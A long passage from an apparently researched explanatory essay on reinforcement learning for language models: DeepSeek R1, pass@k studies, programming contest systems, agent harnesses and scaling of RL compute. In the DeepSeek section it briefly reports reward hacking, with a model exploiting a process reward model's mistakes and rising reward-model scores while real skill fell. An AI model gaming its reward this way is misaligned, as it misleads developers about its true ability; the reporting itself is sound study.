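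Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and surged after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as the model discovering better strategies by itself. But accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when researchers at DeepSeek decided to double the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

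The base model's pretraining text may also have included this style of reasoning. It contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, which took place after both models came out and so could not have been memorized, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

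DeepSeek had tried two more elaborate methods and dropped them. One was a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the second network's mistakes. The other method was Monte Carlo tree search. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of chess, so the researchers capped the number of continuations explored from each point. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value function to guide it, and the researchers could not train one good enough to keep improving the model, as AlphaZero's had.

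The failure of step-by-step rewards fits Sutton's argument well, because those rewards were an attempt to build in human ideas about good reasoning. The failure of tree search fits it less well, because Sutton favors both search and learning. In R1-Zero, learning replaced the search used in AlphaZero's training, and any remaining search happens inside the chain of thought. Guo and colleagues caution that their failures with these methods don't prove either one unworkable.

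### What people added to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at general tasks such as writing. To make a usable product, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages.

The company first collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results. The company trained the base model to imitate this "cold-start" data, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. This reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks but made its output easier to read.

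In the third stage, DeepSeek trained the base model again on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with answers written by the model from the previous stage and filtered for correctness. The remaining 200,000 covered writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, partly with reward models, which are networks that predict which answers people would find helpful or safe. DeepSeek used the reward models only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because when it trained with them for longer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

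The table gives scores on AIME, on a Chinese high-school olympiad, on Codeforces and on AlpacaEval. Codeforces scores programming contests with a rating like Elo, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare models' answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| After cold-start data | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
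| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The cold-start model was much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss on AIME, but the final R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. R1 became far better at general requests, which cannot be checked automatically, so human examples and judgments were most useful where the reward was weakest. People also wrote many of the questions and reference answers used to train both R1-Zero and R1.

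### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to solve new ones, or it may have taught it to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model writes $n$ answers and $c$ are correct, the estimate is

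$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems, it should raise pass@k even when $k$ is large.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the results on the test problems.

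| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the score on a single attempt, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found similar reversals with other models, on programming problems and problems with images. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

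A model could reach a correct AIME answer by a lucky guess, because the answer is just a number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. For most of these problems, both the base model and the trained model had produced at least one valid chain of thought. Guessing can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

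*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the lost solutions to problems that the base model rarely solves. GRPO may cause this loss because a rare success might never appear in a group of 16 sampled answers, so nothing reinforces it, while training on other problems keeps shifting the model toward different habits.

Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one's answers, had the opposite effect. A Qwen model trained on R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was given. DeepSeek had also found that distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when trained instead to imitate R1.

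Yue and colleagues trained for only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training does expand the set of problems a model can solve. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), they found the largest expansion where the starting model was weak. *AuXSpec* also provides some of the best recent evidence that training can expand this set. It describes a model trained to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. With 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. It solved 33 problems only after the training and one only before it. However, the gap was narrowing as the number of attempts grew, and the starting model was not a raw base model because it had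 already learned from worked examples.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) ran the most thorough test on the other side, comparing 20 published models with the versions they started from. Yang splits each gain on a single attempt into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. The third part never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about 3.5% of these successes held up after further attempts and a close reading.

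When token limits were tight, most of the gain came from finishing more answers within the limit. On one set of problems, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68% with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000. In physics, at the token limit used in training, the entire gain of ProRL's second version came from finishing in time. Yang's starting models could already reason at length, which left less for reinforcement learning to add, and eight attempts is a small number. Still, the result shows that some reported gains in reasoning come partly from shorter answers that fit within the limit.

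Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how reinforcement learning changes the text a model writes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. With 256 attempts, this mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the untrained model's variety was still useful. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained one always did, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

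These results suggest that the base model had most of the necessary skills and that training taught it when to use them. But choosing well among familiar steps can be a new ability, just as a chess player can improve without learning new moves. In experiments with small text-editing functions, models that knew two functions separately learned through reinforcement learning to apply them in combinations they had not seen.

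The meaning of the comparison also depends on how many attempts the models get. An untrained AlphaZero network gives every legal move some probability, so it would eventually play a perfect game, but that doesn't mean it can already play chess. Yue and colleagues accept a similar point about random text, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. Someone still has to recognize the correct attempt, though. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A user who doesn't know the answer benefits much more from a model that is usually right than from one that is right once in many attempts.

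For open models of up to 32 billion parameters, the evidence mostly favors the view that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the model already has. The exceptions are cases where the starting model was weak or the training was long. This roughly fits GRPO's arithmetic, because each success makes slightly harder problems solvable often enough to learn from, but this process takes many steps.

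### Pretraining and Sutton's preference for discovery

Whichever side is right, reinforcement learning on language models depends on what pretraining has supplied. Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that this is why reinforcement learning finally works across many tasks. He recalls that the earlier approach succeeded in games but never came close to solving computer use or web browsing, and that an agent trained in one domain was no use in another. He concludes that the earlier approach lacked prior knowledge, which language models get from pretraining. This knowledge may therefore be the most important part of reinforcement learning, ahead of the algorithm and the environment, even though it comes from an unrelated process.

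DeepSeek's experience supports him. Its first attempts used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which repeated themselves as their answers got longer and did not improve on AIME. The same approach worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-Math did improve, presumably because it had been pretrained for mathematics, so size is not the only factor. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) also cites evidence that reinforcement learning works less well on Meta's Llama models than on Alibaba's Qwen models. Yao's argument also implies a limit, since he notes that pretraining on text prepares a model less well for controlling a computer or playing video games, which are further from what people write about online.

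R1-Zero only partly fits Sutton's preference for agents that make their own discoveries. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried, so they gave it no human solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning. Even without such examples, it learned to check and correct its own work more often. But it started from a model that already contained much human knowledge, and in that respect it is closer to AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero.

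According to Yue and colleagues, such prior knowledge lets the model earn its first rewards but also limits what it learns. Answers that depart far from it are usually nonsense and earn nothing, so training keeps the model close to what it already knew. Sutton makes much the same complaint about built-in knowledge. Someone who shares his view could expect a successor to R1-Zero that learns without human text, as AlphaGo Zero learned without human games.

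That step would be much harder for language than it was for Go, where even random play produces a winner. Random tokens almost never form a correct answer, so a model without human text would need some other way to get its first rewards.

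## Programming contests: hand-written strategy against more training

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes something close to a direct test of Sutton's argument within reinforcement learning. For a 2024 programming contest, OpenAI combined extra training with a hand-designed strategy for choosing answers. It later ran a more heavily trained model on the same problems without that strategy, and the later model scored far higher.

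The contest was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which gives high-school students six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has several subtasks, which are easier or harder versions of it with, for example, shorter or longer inputs. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

### How o1-ioi chose its programs

OpenAI's entry, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with additional reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. OpenAI's engineers also wrote a procedure for generating and choosing programs.

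1. They split each problem into its subtasks and gave the model a separate problem statement for each one.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote generators, which produce random test inputs, and validators, which check that an input meets the subtask's conditions. The procedure kept 256 inputs that had each passed at least 75% of the validators.
4. The procedure ran all the programs on these inputs and put two programs in the same cluster if their outputs matched every time.
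5. It rated each program with a learned scoring function and took off points for errors on the generated inputs or failures on the contest's public tests. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it.
6. It went around the subtasks in turn, hardest first, and submitted the best program from the best cluster. After solving a subtask, it discarded programs for harder versions if they disagreed with the solution on the easier inputs.

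Clustering saves submissions, because two programs that agree on 256 inputs will probably get the same score. The engineers set the penalty sizes by random search on problems from earlier olympiads. But much of the procedure relies on knowledge of a single contest and would need rewriting for a contest with different scoring or submission limits.

The system competed live at the 2024 olympiad, with the same ten hours as the students and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. A gold medal required about 360 points.

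| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs picked at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi with a relaxed limit | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

With 213 points, o1-ioi ranked in the 49th percentile. The score under the relaxed limit shows that the model had written many correct programs that the selection procedure failed to pick. The procedure gained 57 points over random picking, out of a possible 206.

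The hand-written strategy was more useful on Codeforces. Extra training raised o1's rating there from 1,673 to 1,807, and the full strategy then raised it to 2,214. About 70% of the strategy's gain came from one simple rule, rejecting any program that failed the public tests.

### What o3 did instead

OpenAI gave o3 each olympiad problem whole, had it write 1,024 programs per problem, and submitted the 50 that had used the most compute to generate. These submissions scored high enough for a gold medal. An earlier version of o3 reached a rating of 2,724 on Codeforces, also without the hand-written strategy.

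During reinforcement learning, o3 learned a way to check its programs. When a fast program is hard to verify, o3 often writes a second one that is slow but simple, such as one that tries every possibility, and compares their outputs on small inputs. This serves some of the same purposes as o1-ioi's test generators and clusters, but nobody at OpenAI had to write it into a procedure.

The comparison is not fully controlled. OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute than o1, and the version it tested on the olympiad problems had also been trained on newer data. OpenAI ran the test after the contest, but says that the model's training data ended before the contest and that a search of that data found none of the problems. It also doesn't report testing o3 with o1-ioi's procedure. The results therefore show that more training helped more than this procedure did, but not whether the procedure would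 have helped o3 as well.

### Contests in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the leading laboratories stopped building special systems for the main programming contests. At that year's informatics olympiad, OpenAI's system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that the company had not trained a custom model for the olympiad.

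Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes the models they used as general-purpose reasoning models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*, the organizers certified Google's result and former medalists graded OpenAI's.

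OpenAI described its methods most explicitly for the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where teams of three students have five hours to solve 12 problems. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system chose its own submissions "with no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" and that OpenAI had not trained a model for the event. The system solved all 12 problems, 11 of them on the first submission. The best human team solved 11 problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have placed it second among the university teams.

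In 2026 OpenAI's system also beat every human at AtCoder, another leading programming contest. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has repeatedly said it does not train its systems for each competition. The system could still have trained on many similar problems, since reasoning models learn partly from programming tasks that software can check.

NVIDIA, by contrast, still trains specialized models for olympiad mathematics (Blakeman, Thomas and colleagues, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026) and for programming contests. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026) trained NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra to imitate worked solutions by GLM-5.2, a stronger model at these problems. They ran it during the 2026 informatics olympiad, under the students' time and submission limits but without official supervision.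 It scored 535.4 points, and the best human scored 498.27.

Their system also used a hand-written loop. In each round, the model writes 200 programs for a problem, and the software submits ten that differ from one another. The software then adds the judge's scores and a few of the best attempts to the prompt for the next round. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the model averaged 304 points with a single program per problem and 502 after five rounds. Gold required 438.3. A much smaller model rose from 130 to 468. Imitation added 150 of those points, a short run of reinforcement learning added 11, and the loop added the remaining 177.

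For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues replaced the last round with a procedure much like o1-ioi's, in which generated test inputs helped rank 1,000 programs. This made little measurable difference. Five later runs with the ordinary loop averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495 to 545.8. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model its scores and having it try again, which requires much less knowledge of the contest than o1-ioi's procedure.

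Hand-written selection has mainly helped weaker models catch up. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used clustering and ranking to bring the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to gold level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems. By November 2026, the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had both scored 100% on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems.

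### The software around agents

Most hand-written procedures today are in the software that runs agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools. Developers call this software a harness. It gives the model its instructions and tools, returns the tools' results, and selects what to keep when the record of the work grows too long. Some developers also prescribe the order of the steps or divide the work among several agents.

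In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he was wrong to expect people to manage groups of agents much as they manage companies, by designing an organization and assigning the work. He calls his mistake an instance of the bitter lesson. His main example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Thousands of agents settled it in 88 hours, exchanging about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI chose the problems, divided the agents into a few groups and redirected them once. Its coding agent, Codex, passed the best ideas between groups, and the agents arranged the rest themselves.

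This shows that agents can do very difficult work with little human organization, though a better design might still have helped. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes agents that bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to their contributions. In several tasks, groups of weaker agents in this market outperformed a stronger system working alone. People designed the market, but the agents learned their own roles in it, so it resembles the general "meta-methods" that Sutton wants people to build.

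The measurements are more careful in software repair. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and requests from public software projects. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add file search and editing tools, long instructions, and automatic shortening of the record. On 445 tasks, the success rates of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models.

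Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything, which earlier comparisons had rarely done. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as switching harness, while switching model changed 26%. The harness made a larger difference with some models. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not let the model continue an answer that had hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Costs varied more, and with one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

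Other comparisons show much larger effects. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) finds differences of 20 points or more between harnesses running Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Some of it may come from how well each harness connects to the test. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Public leaderboards don't separate the effect of this connection from the effect of the harness's design.

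### Where hand-written structure still helps

The benefit of a harness often depends on how capable the model is. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one harness and removed one part at a time. The full version makes the model keep a written plan and gives it special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved.

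| Model | Full harness | Without planning | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The smallest Nemotron model needed both the plan and the special tools. The largest did slightly better with only a command line, at less than half the cost. It could combine several operations in one command, whereas with the special tools it had to do them one at a time. For the two strongest models, planning made little difference to accuracy but cut costs by about 30%, mostly by preventing repeated checks after an edit.

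Mistral's model is an exception to the pattern. It was as strong as the largest Nemotron but lost 23 points without the special tools. It did better without them on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work suits a command line. A harness can therefore help even a strong model if it matches how that model has learned to work.

Managing the record of past work helped all four models when space was short. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and without this management a long task ends when it reaches that limit. Shortening the record raised success by an average of 36 points with room for 32,000 tokens, but by less than 3 with 128,000. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar benefit with about 20,000 tokens. A harness that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The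 same settings helped three other models. These rules contain almost no knowledge of the tasks. They compensate for the limit on how much a model can read at once, so they matter less as that limit rises.

The programmer Stanislav Zmiev draws a stronger conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory* (2026). He argues that each new model makes the workflows people wrote for its predecessor useless, and that many of those workflows remain popular long afterward. He makes an exception for small models that people run on their own computers, which fits the results for the smallest Nemotron.

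Zmiev cites Luu's *agentic testing*, in which Luu asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for the compression format Zstd under 26 different sets of instructions, most of which named a testing method or tool. Agents given no extra instructions did well above average, and those given popular ready-made testing advice did worse. Agents told to write their tests first wrote twice as many but often missed the hard cases. Agents told to use tools for mathematical proof mostly proved things that had little to do with likely bugs.

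But Luu does not conclude that knowledge about testing is useless. The agents tested badly whatever instructions they were given, and when told to use a particular method, they usually applied it only superficially. A short guide that Luu wrote to steer them away from their usual habits did reasonably well. Luu suspects that laboratories could use reinforcement learning to teach agents to test properly, but may not have thought to build the training tasks because few people know how to test well.

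## How much performance extra reinforcement learning buys

OpenAI spent more than ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 did far better in programming contests. This single comparison can't show whether another tenfold increase would improve performance as much. Researchers have used scaling laws to study that question for pretraining since 2020, but there was no large study of it for reinforcement learning on language models until October 2025.

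### A curve with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with more reinforcement learning. Most runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned to reason by imitating worked solutions. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 mathematics problems, and a program checked the final answers. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the model's pass rate, the share of its answers that were correct, on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. A typical run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate answers and 16 to update the model.

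The pass rate $R$ after $C$ GPU-hours followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited training. The midpoint, $C_{\text{mid}}$, is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. $B$ is the steepness, and a higher value means a quicker climb once the gains begin.

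The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and used ScaleRL, the researchers' final recipe. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the measurements from the second half were close to its prediction. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. At 25,000 GPU-hours, for example, $(10{,}909/25{,}000)^{1.70}$ is 0.244, so the model has made $1/(1 + 0.244)$, or 80%, of its total gain. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

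| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 (extrapolated) | 99% |

The second 50,000 GPU-hours produced about 5% of the gain. With a hypothetical starting pass rate of 30%, that would be 1.6 percentage points.

Pretraining loss follows a power law, falling by about 3% with each doubling of compute over many orders of magnitude. Well past its midpoint, the S-curve for reinforcement learning also approximates a power law, $R \approx A - D/C^{B}$, where $D$ is a constant. But its exponent is 1.70, compared with 0.05 for pretraining, so each doubling removes about two-thirds of the remaining distance to the ceiling $A$, and little is left to gain after a few doublings.

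The comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning. The pretraining law applies when the model and its data grow along with the compute, whereas Khatri and colleagues kept one model and trained it repeatedly on the same problems. A language model of fixed size would also eventually stop improving during pretraining.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of the long training run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the run leveled off near 65%.

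### What raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one design choice at a time in a basic recipe similar to GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, using about 4,000 GPU-hours per run. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL, reversed one choice at a time, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours.

In the first set of tests, several choices changed the ceiling. The largest reported gain, from 52% to 61%, came from calculating the network's final layer more precisely in both the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model. The two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training algorithm depends on the ratio of those probabilities. A different training objective, CISPO, also raised the ceiling considerably. With GRPO, a token stops contributing to training once its probability has changed too much, while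 CISPO limits the token's weight but still uses it.

In the second set of tests, no single choice changed the ceiling much. All versions finished within 2 percentage points of each other, the margin of error the researchers found by repeating a run. The versions did differ in speed. For example, going back from CISPO to a GRPO-style objective lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. Probably the basic recipe was unstable and any of several repairs could help it, so each became partly redundant once the others were in place. The high-precision final layer still helped when the researchers trained a larger model.

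In both sets of tests, some choices mainly affected speed, including how to average over long and short answers and how to scale the advantages. With the total number of answers fixed, it also made little difference whether the model wrote many answers to a few problems or a few answers to many problems. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) later studied this question of how best to use compute for sampling answers.

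The changes that reliably raised ScaleRL's ceiling were larger batches, longer answers and a larger model.

| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer answers both slow the early gains. If the model again starts at 30%, the formula gives 59% after 10,000 GPU-hours for the standard version and 46% for the one with larger batches, which catches up only at about 38,000 GPU-hours. A team that could run only 10,000 GPU-hours of tests would therefore choose the standard version, even though larger batches give better results in long runs. The larger model doesn't slow the early gains, and it passed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning.

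Khatri and colleagues call this an instance of the bitter lesson, and it resembles Sutton's point about researchers who judge methods on too small a budget. But none of the methods compared contains any knowledge of mathematics, so the experiment doesn't test human knowledge against general methods. The basic recipe stalled at 52% because of an error in the arithmetic that people had to find, which counts against the idea that compute alone is enough.

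The ceiling is also specific to one model and one collection of problems. The researchers saw similar curves when they trained on mathematics and programming together, and scores on AIME 2024 also rose. They did not test how the ceiling changes with more training problems, or whether the curve holds for agents working on long tasks.

### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to expect poor returns from reinforcement learning. He compares how much information, in bits, a model can receive from each token it processes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

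In pretraining, every token is a lesson. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the amount at about 3 bits per token for most of the training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole chain of thought and then learns only whether the answer was right. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in that result is

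$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result gives an average of exactly 1 bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time. At a 1% success rate, it gives $0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145$, or about 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain. It also gives about 0.08 bits at 99%. This is a problem for anyone who needs a very reliable system, because they have to keep training on tasks the model nearly always gets right.

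An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 1 bit, while pretraining on the same number of tokens offers about 30,000 bits. At a success rate of 1%, the ratio rises to about 370,000. Ord guesses that the hardest tasks agents could manage in 2025 took about a million tokens each, which would make the ratio 3 million even at the ideal success rate. The ratio keeps growing as laboratories train on longer tasks. An agent that learned only from whether month-long projects succeeded would get at most one bit from each project.

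In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast website, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that reinforcement learning can only come last in training. Scaling laws imply that raising a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much pretraining compute as raising it from one in 100 to one in ten. Most of a model's development, measured by compute, therefore happens at success rates so low that a pass-or-fail reward provides almost no information. Patel concludes that this order is why reinforcement learning seems to draw out abilities the model already has.

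Ord describes these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn rather than measurements of what it does learn. He also accepts that the argument may be much weaker than it first appears.

### Ord's estimates and the share of compute

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute while answering raised its AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep on a logarithmic scale. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 agrees fairly well, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold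 increase.

Ord then asks how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He takes this step to improve performance about as much as using 1,000 times the compute while answering. By his reasoning, reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so matching the step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

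The last figure is very sensitive to its assumptions. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, one of Ord's two sources for the 1,000, ten times as much training was worth about 15 times as much search. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training would be worth about 225 times as much search, and the million would shrink to about 50,000, which is still very large.

Even with these returns, more reinforcement learning was good value at first, because companies had spent so little on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of only 9%. If it already costs as much as pretraining, the same step raises the total from 2 to 11 times that cost, a 5.5-fold increase.

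Laboratories rarely disclose where they fall between these two cases. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord believed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had forecast that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the limit of total training compute within perhaps a year, then slow to the overall growth rate of about fourfold a year.

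Ord concluded that companies could afford one or two more jumps, and that further progress would then depend mostly on running models for longer on each question, which adds to a company's costs every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both parts of this conclusion. The slopes come from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis, and a better algorithm can change the slopes. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's. If leading laboratories had made a similar improvement, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become a 100-fold one. However, those experiments were much smaller than OpenAI's, and ScaleRL's performance eventually levelled off.

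The cost of reasoning also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate how well small, cheap models work in real use.

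Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning improves performance largely by making longer answers useful. His exchange rate therefore can't be taken too literally. A model without this training can't match one that has had it just by using 100 times as many tokens, because it hasn't been trained to make use of them.

### Fewer bits, but more useful ones

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says he found Ord's reasoning persuasive at first but could not reconcile it with results. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he observes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be almost impossible in pretraining.

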